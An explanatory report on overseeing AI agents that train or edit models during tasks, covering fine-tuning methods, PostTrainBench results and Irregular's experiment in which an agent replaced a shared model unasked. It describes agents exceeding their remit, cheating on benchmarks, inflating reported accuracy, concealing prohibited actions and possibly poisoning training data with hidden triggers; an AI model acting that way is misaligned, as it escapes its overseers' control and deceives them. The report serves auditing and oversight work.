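# Overseeing AI agents that train their own specialised models during a task

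## What it means for an agent to train a model during a task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, reading files and calling other software, using the results to choose each next step. Agents can now also train another model as one of these steps. An agent that does this is a *parent agent*, and the model it trains during the task is a *sub-model*. Sub-models tend to be small and specialised, and the person who set the task may never learn that one existed.

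In an ordinary case, a company asks an agent to sort 200,000 customer support messages into eight categories. The agent could read every message itself, but that would be slow and cost money for each one. Instead, it reads 4,000 messages, assigns each a category, and trains a small classifier (a model whose only output is a category) on these examples. It then uses the classifier to sort the remaining 196,000.

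This is often a sensible choice. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) worked with 47,837 IT support tickets, also in eight categories. Gupta further trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on a single graphics processor, and it classified 87.9% of a 1,000-ticket sample correctly. The best of four larger models, working from written instructions alone, classified 47.7% of the same tickets correctly. The comparison favours the small model, which had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the larger ones saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories. The larger models were also cheap ones, well short of the best now available. Gupta's labels came with the dataset, whereas in the support-message case they come from the parent agent. If the agent consistently misreads one category, the classifier learns that error and repeats it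 across all the messages. Even at 87.9% accuracy, it would misclassify nearly 24,000 of the 196,000 messages.

### How the training works

An agent usually starts with a *base model*, which has already learned general patterns of language, and trains it further on a smaller set of data chosen for the job. This is called *fine-tuning*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it particularly for narrow industrial tasks, where a small specialised model can outperform a much larger general one. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

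In supervised fine-tuning the data are pairs, an input *x* and the output *y* that the model ought to give. Training adjusts the weights Φ to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired output, and $P_\Phi$ is the probability the model gives it after seeing the input and the tokens before it. In the support-message case, *y* is the name of a category. The sum grows as the classifier gives a higher probability to the category the parent agent wrote down, even if that category is wrong.

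In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require examples of the desired output. It suits work that a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests. The known danger is *reward hacking*, where the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This can happen because training favours anything that raises the reward, including methods that whoever wrote the rule did not anticipate.

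*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. The support-message classifier is an example, since it is trained on the agent's own labels. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) traces the idea to work in 2006, in which a teacher model labelled a large amount of unlabelled data and a smaller student model learned from the labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a large-scale example. The company Essential AI had a model with 32 billion weights label web documents, fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on those labels, and ran the smaller model over 23.6 billion documents. The smaller model's agreement with other annotators was within 3% of its teacher's.

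An average like that can hide uneven losses. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), a later project on the same labels, an even smaller classifier was given only the opening of each document. It lost 7.5% in accuracy overall, but 17.4% on a label that depends on the whole document and only 2.1% on judging whether a text was timely. A student model can also learn traits that the labels don't describe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes students that acquire a teacher's quirks from unrelated data, mostly when both derive from the same model.

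Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory and leaves a full-size copy behind for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this that has become standard. They left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them. Most of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted version is

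$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r*, the rank, is far smaller than *d* or *k*. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added, but it takes far fewer numbers to specify. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that Hu and colleagues used, one such matrix measured 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million numbers. With *r* = 4, *B* and *A* together hold 98,304. Training touches only those. *B* starts at zero, so at the first step *W'* equals *W* and the sub-model behaves exactly like its base model.

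The *B* and *A* pairs for all the matrices that training adapts make up a *LoRA adapter*. For GPT-3, the adapter was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. This matters to auditors because an agent can keep an adapter that small from every run, so storage is a poor reason for deleting one. The adapter is useless without the exact *W* it belongs to. Anyone can also merge the two and save only the sum, in which case the only way to tell what the new training changed is to subtract the original base model, if it is on record.

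This no longer requires a laboratory. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a run in which a coding agent picks the hardware, writes the training script, submits the job and publishes the finished model. The run cost about thirty cents and took about twenty minutes. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page lists 34,575 installs of the plugin that gives the company's coding agent this ability.

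### Where the sub-model goes afterwards

How much oversight a sub-model needs depends a lot on what happens to it after training. It may be discarded after one batch of work, stay in use as part of a larger system, or replace the model that runs the agent.

The support-message classifier is used for only one job, so its mistakes are limited to 196,000 messages. The company can check a few hundred of them by hand, chosen at random, and have the job redone. But a model's outputs can outlast the model. Essential AI's labels stay attached to every document in a public dataset, and other people use them to choose training data for their own models. If an agent deletes a one-off classifier, it also deletes the best evidence of why the classifier put a message in a particular category.

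A component keeps working on inputs that did not exist when it was trained. One example is the support assistant for users of a computing centre in *Before the Ticket* (2026), though people, not an agent, trained its sub-model. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on resolved support tickets, and stopped when its error on unseen tickets began to rise while its error on the training tickets kept falling, a sign that it was memorising. An agent now calls the model as one of two tools and merges the answers. The model receives only a rewritten version of the latest question, not the conversation. If somebody changes the rewriting step, the model's answers may get worse even though the model itself is unchanged. So a single check at the start is not enough, and somebody has to be responsible for the component for as long as it runs.

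Models trained for a single use also become components without anyone deciding that they should. The agent saves the model file, so it is still available for reuse when next month's batch arrives.

The need for oversight is greatest where the new model replaces the one that runs the agent. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempts simulated household tasks, then studies the record of its failures and rewrites part of its own weights. It writes the change directly, as a few lines of code, so this is not fine-tuning in the strict sense. It keeps an edit only if the edited version still outperforms the unedited one on practice tasks set aside for this comparison. Over four rounds, with no person involved, it kept one edit, which raised the share of tasks completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. A smaller version of the agent edited itself without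 running any tests, and only the final check on reserved tasks prevented that edit from being kept.

That check is a useful but narrow safeguard, because household tasks test only the behaviour needed to complete them. If the edit had also changed how the agent responds to dangerous requests, the check would not have detected it. Each round of changes also starts from the agent the last round produced, so an unnoticed fault becomes part of the system that judges the next edit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies weight updates as the way an agent could alter its own values and objectives, and advises keeping them out of production systems altogether. These updates can happen even when nobody has designed the system to make them. In an experiment described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent replaced the model that ran both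 an application and future copies of the agent.

This ranking holds only when the stakes are similar. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility among the factors that should determine how closely to watch a delegated task. By these criteria, a one-off classifier that picks which customer accounts to close deserves more attention than a permanent component that suggests tags.

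### From the user's intention to the learned behaviour

A sub-model comes last in a chain of delegation that starts with the user. The parent agent interprets what the user wants and writes that interpretation down as a training objective, and the sub-model learns some behaviour that scores well on the objective. Some of what the user wanted can be lost at each step.

| Link | In the support-message case | Audit question |
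|---|---|---|
| The user's intention | Each customer's message reaches a team that can help | What did the user need the result for? |
| The parent agent's reading | Give each message one of eight categories | Did the agent understand the request, and did the request leave room for training a model? |
| The written objective | Match the agent's labels on 4,000 messages | Would a model with a perfect score give the user what they wanted? |
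| The learned behaviour | Some rule, perhaps based on a few telling words, that reproduces those labels | Does the model behave the same way on messages unlike the ones it learned from? |

Gupta's ticket-routing example illustrates a loss at the third link. Gupta counted a correct route as free, a ticket passed to a human as costing one unit, and a wrong route as costing five, because a misdirected ticket still needs a human after a delay. Under these illustrative prices, a simple statistical classifier that passed its least certain tickets to a person cost 38% less than the same classifier routing everything, and its wrong routes fell from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%. An agent that writes "maximise accuracy" as its objective leaves out the option of asking a person. Nothing fails as a result, and the accuracy figure is correct, but the company pays for the misdirected tickets.

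A team at DeepMind drew a related distinction in 2018, which Analytics India Magazine summarised as one between the designer's wishes, the blueprint used to build the system, and the resulting behaviour. A parent agent adds a link to this chain, because a machine now writes the blueprint, working from someone else's wishes. Tomašev and colleagues argue that small mismatches of intent spread quickly as such chains lengthen. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking about them, and propose agents that stop and query ambiguous requests. A parent agent can do this, but a training run will optimise whatever objective it gets, so any doubt about the objective has to be raised before the run starts.

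At the last link, a model can score well on the right objective and still have learned to pursue something else, which is the problem of inner alignment.

### Accident, corner-cutting and deliberate planting

Suppose the classifier files complaints about a billing fault under "general feedback", where nobody reads them. This could have happened in three different ways.

A flaw in the trained model may be accidental. For example, the parent agent might misunderstand forty billing complaints, label them wrongly, and train the classifier on those labels. Accidents can also have effects well beyond the task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. A filter for toxic content would not flag such examples because they contain none.

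Or the agent cut a corner. Billing complaints were hard to tell apart from refund requests and lowered the accuracy figure, so the agent merged them into an easier category and reported the higher figure. It wanted a better figure, or at least acted as if it did, and meant no harm to the customers. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* notes that agents sometimes cheat on one benchmark built to measure how well they train models on their own.

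Somebody could also have planted the behaviour by adding a few dozen messages with false labels, so that the model would miss complaints containing a certain phrase. In principle, the parent agent could have done this. Anthropic lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the risk pathways it examined for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company also expects hidden behaviours planted this way to be "especially difficult to catch", in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

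An auditor has to tell these apart because different checks catch them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that in general, where there is no adversary, ordinary engineering practice such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. A random sample of sorted messages would expose the mislabelled billing complaints in an afternoon. It would also expose the folded category if somebody other than the agent draws the sample and knows what the categories were at the start. It would probably miss a trigger phrase that occurs in one message out of ten thousand. To catch that, the auditor needs to know where each training example came from.

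The training data alone may not show whether an agent meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies training sets made of harmless requests that a model at first refuses, paired with ordinary harmless answers, and examines when the model's new willingness carries over to harmful requests. An agent could assemble such a set by accident or on purpose, and each example would pass inspection in both cases. The difference would be in the record of how the agent chose the examples.

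### Why approval of the parent agent does not cover the sub-model

An organisation that approves an agent has, at best, tested one set of weights with certain tools and instructions. The sub-model has different weights, and its behaviour depends on data and an objective that the agent picked later, so those tests do not cover it. The base model may have its own approval, but that does not carry over to the sub-model because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training.

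Approving an agent's individual actions does not mean approving their combined effect. A company may allow an agent to run training jobs and to deploy software, but Irregular concluded from its experiments that the two permissions together can produce lasting changes "that were never separately authorized". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that once a delegate can delegate further, the conditions attached to the original authority become harder to track. It proposes, among other remedies, a fixed limit on how many times authority may be passed on. If the parent agent may read customer records, somebody still has to decide whether a model trained on those records may answer questions from the public.

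A trained model is harder to check than a script. A person can read a script and see what it will do, but nobody can do this with a model's weights, whether there are 98,304 of them or several billion. A model that stays in service will also meet inputs that no one has checked. There is some case for treating a small classifier that is used only once like the scripts agents write all day without individual approval, because the company can check the sorted messages themselves. A workable middle course is to approve a class of training runs in advance, with limits on the base model, the data, the purpose and how long the model may be used, and to require separate approval for anything outside those limits.

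In the Hugging Face example, a casual approval at the confirmation step falls far short of this. Before it starts, the agent displays the base model, dataset, method, hardware, expected time and cost. It then adds, "The model will be pushed to Hub automatically. Should I submit?" The Hub is Hugging Face's online model repository. A user who answers yes agrees to both the run and the upload twenty minutes before there is a model to test.

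## How agents train models, and how well they do it

Software could choose and train models by itself before language-model agents existed. The field that built it goes by the name of automated machine learning, or AutoML, and its central problem is to pick a learning algorithm and the settings for that algorithm at the same time. Suppose the company with the support messages already had a few thousand labelled ones and gave them to an AutoML program. The program might try decision trees of various depths, then neural networks of various sizes. Tree depth means nothing to a network, so the program has to search over pairs, each made up of an algorithm *A* and a setting λ that belongs to it:

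$$(A^*, \lambda^*) = \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda_A} L\big(A_\lambda(D_{\text{train}}),\, D_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of algorithms and $\Lambda_A$ is the range of settings allowed for each. $A_\lambda(D_{\text{train}})$ is the trained model, and *L* is its loss, a measure of its errors, on validation data $D_{\text{valid}}$ that it did not train on. Most programs repeat the calculation over several splits of the data and average the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one lucky split.

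People collect the data, choose the loss and write the two lists before the search begins, which fixes nearly everything in this formula. The program may return a poor model, but it can't return one from outside the lists or one trained on data nobody supplied. An auditor who has checked the data, the loss and the lists therefore knows the limits of what the program could have done.

For an agent that trains language models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) writes the problem like this:

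$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} E(\theta_s)$$

Here *s* is a whole training solution, including getting the data. The solution produces a model, $\theta_s$, which a fixed evaluator, *E*, scores. The agent may find a dataset on the web, write examples itself or have another model write them. Time and money limit it to a finite number of attempts, and it submits the one with the highest score.

In a benchmark, a person still sets *E*, but in ordinary work the agent may have to supply that too. The company in the original example had no labelled messages, so its agent would write the labels for both training and testing. If it misread a category, the error would go into both sets of labels.

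### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 working as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, to improve how well Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with about four billion weights, did on HumanEval. In that test, a model completes short Python functions from a written description.

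The agent began by listing seven tasks, checking the clock and the processor, and testing the untrained model on 20 problems, none of which it solved. The agent then searched the web for a public set of coding exercises and wrote a script to train a LoRA adapter on it. The script filtered out any exercise that defined a function with a name on a list of more than 70, including names from HumanEval. This guards against exact copies of test questions, but a copy with a new function name would get through.

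The agent's first training run failed because it hit a time limit. The agent had set it to go through 203,178 examples twice, and after five hours and 43 minutes it was 38% complete, with an estimated nine hours to go. The full run would have taken almost 15 hours, which exceeded the ten-hour budget. The agent could have estimated the running time from the speed of the first few hundred steps.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the training run to 20,000 examples and a single pass. This run finished, but the test program crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs the file because it also processes images, and downloaded it from the base model's online repository. The new model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A final run, with up to 30,000 examples and two passes, raised this to 37.3%.

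The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. Using Claude cost $4.62, much less than the $23 to $28 that renting the processor would have cost at the prices Rank and colleagues assume.

An auditor reading this log would find most of it reassuring, since the agent took a baseline, filtered its data and dealt with each failure by finding the cause. The headline improvement needs more care. The starting point of 0% is rough, because a model that could solve 14% of the problems would fail all of a random 20 about one time in twenty. The agent also used 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems to decide which version was better, so it made its choice on nearly the whole test. This matters little with two versions to choose between, but an agent that keeps the best of twenty attempts will be picking partly for luck.

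### How well agents do on PostTrainBench

The run comes from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues built to measure how well agents do *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw base model into a useful assistant. Its 28 tasks pair each of four small base models with each of seven tests. Two of the tests are in mathematics, and the others cover coding, graduate-level science, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program). The agent gets the base model, the test's evaluation script, internet access and ten hours on one processor, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for violations, and a run that breaks the rules receives the untrained model's score.

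The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of test *i* is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the untrained models and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ that of the versions their makers tuned for release. Tests on which the makers gained little therefore count for more. The harder mathematics test, AIME 2025, makes up about 23% of the total and function calling about 7%.

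In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without further training, and the makers' tuned versions scored 51.1%. The best agent therefore roughly tripled the base models' score but closed less than half of the gap to the makers' versions, which were made with far more time and computing power.

Much of that improvement was fairly shallow. Untrained models lose many marks by giving their answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the same base models scored 18.1% without any training. On the multiple-choice science test, the models that Opus 4.6 trained averaged 25.5%, up from 8.5%, but random guessing would score 25%. The increase on this test accounts for about a quarter of the agent's total gain under the benchmark's weights. Rank and colleagues expect the climb from 7.5% to around 30% to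 be relatively easy because teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough.

Function calling supplied about a third of the gain despite its low weight. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the base models' score only from 1.5% to 1.7%, while the models Opus 4.6 trained averaged 75.9%. Agents also beat the developers' own tuned models on function calling. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's tuned version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the version Hugging Face had trained for tool use. The margin was much smaller on the science test, where the agent-trained Gemma scored 33% and Google's version scored 31%.

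The makers had a harder task, because their models also have to hold a conversation, write code and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent's model only had to call functions. But for a parent agent that needs a component for one job, the relevant comparison is how well the models do that job.

Agents don't always get such good results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% model, averaged only 30.8% on function calling across all its runs, with a standard deviation of about 51 points. Some of that spread comes from runs where it trained on the test's own questions and so fell back to the untrained score. Even Opus 4.6 varied by nearly 18 points on the same test. A company that lets an agent train one sub-model gets the result of a single run, and it can't tell from the agent's benchmark average how well that run went.

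Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes the overall score as a reflection of "broad post-training competence". That is a fair description of the agent, but each of the 28 models the agent produces is a specialist, scored only on its own specialty.

### Why agents get stuck

Agents could use any training method, but Rank and colleagues found from the training scripts that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with simple rewards for a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks, but Opus 4.6 in only 3%. Agents differed more in how much of the model they changed. GPT-5.3 Codex trained a LoRA adapter almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed all the weights in about two-thirds of cases. Agents put their effort into revising the data and settings,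 and some folders held ten successive versions of one script.

*TrainExplorer* calls an agent's habit of sticking with one training strategy "strategy lock-in", and measures it by how often the agent changes its training objective or data source between runs. Claude Code did so 9.5% of the time. In one run on HumanEval, it reached its best score after a little over four hours, then spent the remaining time adjusting the data mixture without improving that score.

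The remedy in that work has two parts. Before training starts, one agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers and draws up a range of strategies that suit the task. Each round may then change either the data processing or the training, but not both, and another agent compares the result with the round it started from. The rate of strategy changes rose to 37.5%. The system scored 39.0% overall on the benchmark, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code using the same underlying model, GLM-5.2. In a trial on one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the rule of one change at a time lowered it by 3.6.

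The rule of changing one component at a time would also help an auditor. If an agent changes both the data and the training method in the same round and the sub-model starts behaving oddly, the auditor can't tell from the log which change was responsible. If only one component differs, the auditor can compare the two rounds directly. The rule slows the agent down, but scores in this experiment still went up.

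In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead gave the agent a set procedure to follow. The agent must check how the test presents its questions before choosing a format for the training data, and must do a small trial run before the full one. After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the faults come from the data, the training or the way the model receives its questions. Then it logs the reason for the round, the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), the data, method, settings, result and next step. With this procedure, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and that of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

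To see which steps mattered, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time, using GPT-5.4 and a single base model:

| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 32.6% |
| Without the data steps | 29.1% |
| Without planning and logging | 24.1% |
| Without the evaluation steps | 24.0% |
| Without the training steps | 20.2% |
| No set procedure at all | 26.7% |

Three of the incomplete procedures did worse than no procedure at all. The steps may depend on one another, or the differences may be partly noise, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But without planning and logging, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%, because the agent lost track of which model to test and which fixes it had already made. Yu and colleagues removed planning and logging together, so the missing log may not explain the whole increase. Still, an agent that works for many hours seems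 to need much the same record that an auditor does, which weakens the argument that logging is a burden on the work.

An auditor would worry that the 15 sample answers come with the correct ones beside them, because on PostTrainBench this means the agent reads test questions and their solutions just before it decides what data to use next.

### Later scores, and a small model that learned to train others

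Scores have risen since March, but the benchmark has changed too. Its makers released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and by September version 1.2 had rules for a judge that checks how agents use outside model services. The people who publish results also use different hardware and different supporting software. These are the main figures:

| What did the training | Score | Conditions |
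|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Original version, March 2026 |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 30.0% | Run by its developers on a weaker processor, with the set procedure from Yu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | Official result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | Official result |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | Run by RSI-Dojo's developers, in the same conditions as their own model |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | Run with the planning system in *TrainExplorer* |
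| The makers' own teams | 51.1% | Reference score, without the ten-hour limit |

GPT-5.4's score varied by about eight points depending on the conditions. It scored 20.2% in the March paper and 19.0% in the later official results, while Yu and colleagues measured 23.2% without their procedure and 26.9% with it. That range is as wide as the gap between several of the rows above, so the table can't support a single trend line, but it does show that agents have passed the 30% that formatting alone might explain. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4% across all four base models, well above the makers' 85.0%, so the narrow win from March no longer depends on a few good runs. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what an agent can do now.

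The RSI-Dojo row is the most important one for oversight. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught an open model with 35 billion weights to train other models. To collect practice tasks, they used an automated pipeline that searched three years of papers from seven conferences, along with an existing collection of tests, and found 547 candidates. The pipeline got 315 of them running and kept 281. It kept a task only if a stronger model beat a small untrained one by at least ten percentage points, which excluded tasks so easy or so hard that both models scored alike.

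More capable agents then worked on these tasks, and Gao and colleagues kept 324 of their sessions as training data. They excluded sessions with bad working habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at any of the failures, and sessions whose final model was no better than the one they started with. Fine-tuning the open model on the remaining sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%. It had completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks before fine-tuning, but afterwards it completed one in all 28 and improved the base model in 26.

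Using both filters worked better than using either alone. Gao and colleagues tested them on a shorter version of the benchmark that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, in which 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the makers' tuned models. Training on sessions chosen only for good results gave a score of 26, compared with 31 for sessions chosen only for good habits and 53 for sessions that passed both filters. An agent trained only on successful sessions presumably also learns from those that succeeded by luck.

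The result has limits. The open model scored zero on competition mathematics in the shorter test, and Gao and colleagues downloaded suitable datasets for it in advance, so it had less searching to do. The model learned to carry out known recipes well, but none of these benchmarks requires an agent to invent a new one. Gao and colleagues also did not use the model to train its own successor.

Even so, it did slightly better than GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. Gao and colleagues have put their code and data online, and an organisation can run a model of this size on its own machines. No outside provider can then see or refuse the training jobs, so any record of what the agent trained has to come from the organisation itself.

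### When the sub-model becomes a tool

PostTrainBench ends when the agent hands over its model. In ordinary work, the parent agent may keep the model and use it for the rest of the task, as it would use a search engine. The Hugging Face plugin that lets a coding agent submit its own training jobs makes this easy. LoRA adapters reduce the computing resources needed, because many adapters can share one copy of the base model and software can switch between them from request to request. An agent could use one adapter to sort messages and another to draft the replies.

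The base model's name is no longer enough for an auditor to identify what produced an answer. The record has to show which adapter, and which version of it, was active at each call. An adapter attached to the wrong release of its base model may run without an error message but give worse answers.

A sub-model may also get its behaviour from a model that isn't part of the finished system. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its runs, mostly for health advice and creative writing, where no simple check can separate good answers from bad ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The benchmark allows this, but the sub-model's lineage (everything it came from) then includes a teacher as well as a base model.

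More evidence exists about the ordinary programs that agents write as tools for themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that change themselves as they work, found that these agents created or reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. A tool can do what the agent wanted and still have a security hole, and an agent that saves the tool repeats the vulnerability each time it uses it.

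The reuse problem also applies to sub-models. An agent that keeps a classifier because it worked last month has no more reason to check it for hidden faults than it would a script. The 76% figure counts weaknesses in code, so it can't be applied to sub-models. Security scanners and human reviewers can catch many code weaknesses, but to catch a sub-model's faults they would have to find the inputs that make it fail.

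Gao and colleagues come closest to measuring a defect rate for agent-trained models. They examined 100 sessions by capable agents that were already following a set procedure. In 23 sessions, the agent mishandled the marker that tells a model where to end its answer, so the trained model didn't stop properly. The agent used too little data in 22 sessions, used more than 90% synthetic data in 22, and produced no final model in 4. Extra instructions aimed at these faults cut the number of sessions with end-marker errors to 14 and the number with too little data to 3. Anyone would notice these faults on first using the model, yet capable agents left them in. A fault that appears only on rare inputs would be much easier for both the agent and whoever reuses its model to miss.

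## Training that nobody requested, and who should approve it

In each benchmark run described so far, the agent trained a model because a person had asked it to. In September 2026 Irregular, an AI security company, reported an experiment in which an agent trained a model without being asked.

Irregular used a single open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) in two roles. One copy ran a coding agent. The other ran an application that turned plain English into kelp, a database query language that Irregular had made up. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint. If a user typed "in table rows add rating minus 1.09 as a new column", the application was supposed to produce this:

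`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

No model could have learned kelp beforehand, and the application started at 0% on a reserved set of queries.

Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation tools, training utilities and the model's weights, and it could deploy new versions. It traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and replaced the original with the new version. Any coding agent started after that would run on the new weights too.

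From an engineering standpoint, this was a reasonable reading of the request. A model that has never seen kelp needs the language's grammar and some examples, which the application can add to every prompt or training can put into the weights. Irregular had specified only the outcome, so the request ruled out neither method.

The agents' surroundings strongly affected whether they proposed fine-tuning. They were more likely to propose it when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. That fits the failed runs and mishandled end markers described in the last section. This unreliability is a safeguard, but it won't last, because Gao and colleagues have already taught a small open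 model to finish its training runs reliably.

### What came along with the repair

Irregular demonstrated two kinds of damage from updates like this. In one, the updated model absorbed sensitive information during training and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the desired outputs, so if one of those outputs contains a password, the model becomes more likely to write that password. Even if the company locks or deletes the original file, a copy of the password remains in the weights, where a file search won't find it. A classifier that can only name one of eight categories can't reproduce a password.

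In the other demonstration, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier. *Your Agent May Misevolve* uses the word "misevolution" for cases like this, in which an agent that changes itself develops unintended behaviour without any outside attack. The model may have lost the refusal because the training data for a translator consists of requests it should fulfil, which give it no practice at refusing.

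Both changes reached every service and every coding agent that used the shared model. An ordinary loss of skill would spread the same way. *Adaptive operator v4* is a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model with nine billion weights. Its developer trained it to start each answer with a marker for how much computation the task needed, and to format its calls to other software correctly. It learned both, but its coding ability fell by 47 percentage points. The developer published it as a research artifact with a warning, so little harm came of it. In a system like Irregular's, a loss that large would also impair the agent that has to maintain the system, and presumably make it less able to notice and repair the damage it had done.

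### What a staged environment can tell us

The experiment shows that an agent can go from an ordinary maintenance request to replacing a model without anyone suggesting it. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Irregular put training tools and a working deployment path within the agent's reach, chose a task on which the model scored zero, and had the agent and the application share a checkpoint. Similarly, the demonstrations of harm prove that an update can leak a secret or remove a refusal, but not that a typical update does.

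Many companies don't meet these conditions today. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, writes that most enterprises leave the core weights of a frontier model to its provider. An agent that runs on a provider's model can't replace that model, but it can train a separate sub-model and connect an application to it.

But the conditions are becoming more common. Irregular points out that companies are hosting capable open models themselves to save money and keep data in-house, and tens of thousands of users have installed the plugin that lets a coding agent submit training jobs. An organisation can check whether it is exposed by listing which agents have permission to write to the weights of a model in service, even if it doesn't know how common the problem is overall. In most organisations, probably no agent should have that permission.

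### Deciding whether the task includes training

Approval should start with the scope of the task, before the agent does anything. For the kelp repair, the instruction could have read: "Fix the application's code, prompts and settings. Do not change any model's weights. If you think that is necessary, stop and explain why." Irregular's request left open whether the agent could change a model's weights, and this wording would have settled it.

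Trying the application first also makes sense as engineering. *SIA-W*, a system that improves both an agent's surrounding software and its weights, starts on the weights only once the software has matured. Adding this second stage raised its score on LawBench, a set of legal tasks, by 16 percentage points over changes to the software alone. A permanent ban on training would give up gains like this, so the instruction should let the agent ask for permission to train.

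The rule should cover direct edits to weights as well as training, because an agent can change a model without a training run. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, quotes a paper by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra directly edited about 128,000 of the 800 million weights (0.016%) in a small Qwen model. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, because the edit fixed a fault that had trapped it in loops of repeated reasoning. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights and those of a deliberately damaged copy of itself. Critics whom Willison cites object that the GPT-6 Astra paper does not clearly separate what a model can do by reading raw numbers from what it can do by running code, and that the repair followed the steps a human researcher would take. They may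 well be right, but the same permissions are needed, because the edit changes the model file in use either way and a rule that forbids only "training jobs" would allow it.

An agent may ignore a written limit. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that measured how often models tried an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach their goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and the models often failed to admit it afterwards. These were cybersecurity tests, where the work consists of getting past barriers, so the rate in software maintenance could be much lower. But even at 1%, a company that runs thousands of maintenance tasks would need something firmer than a written instruction.

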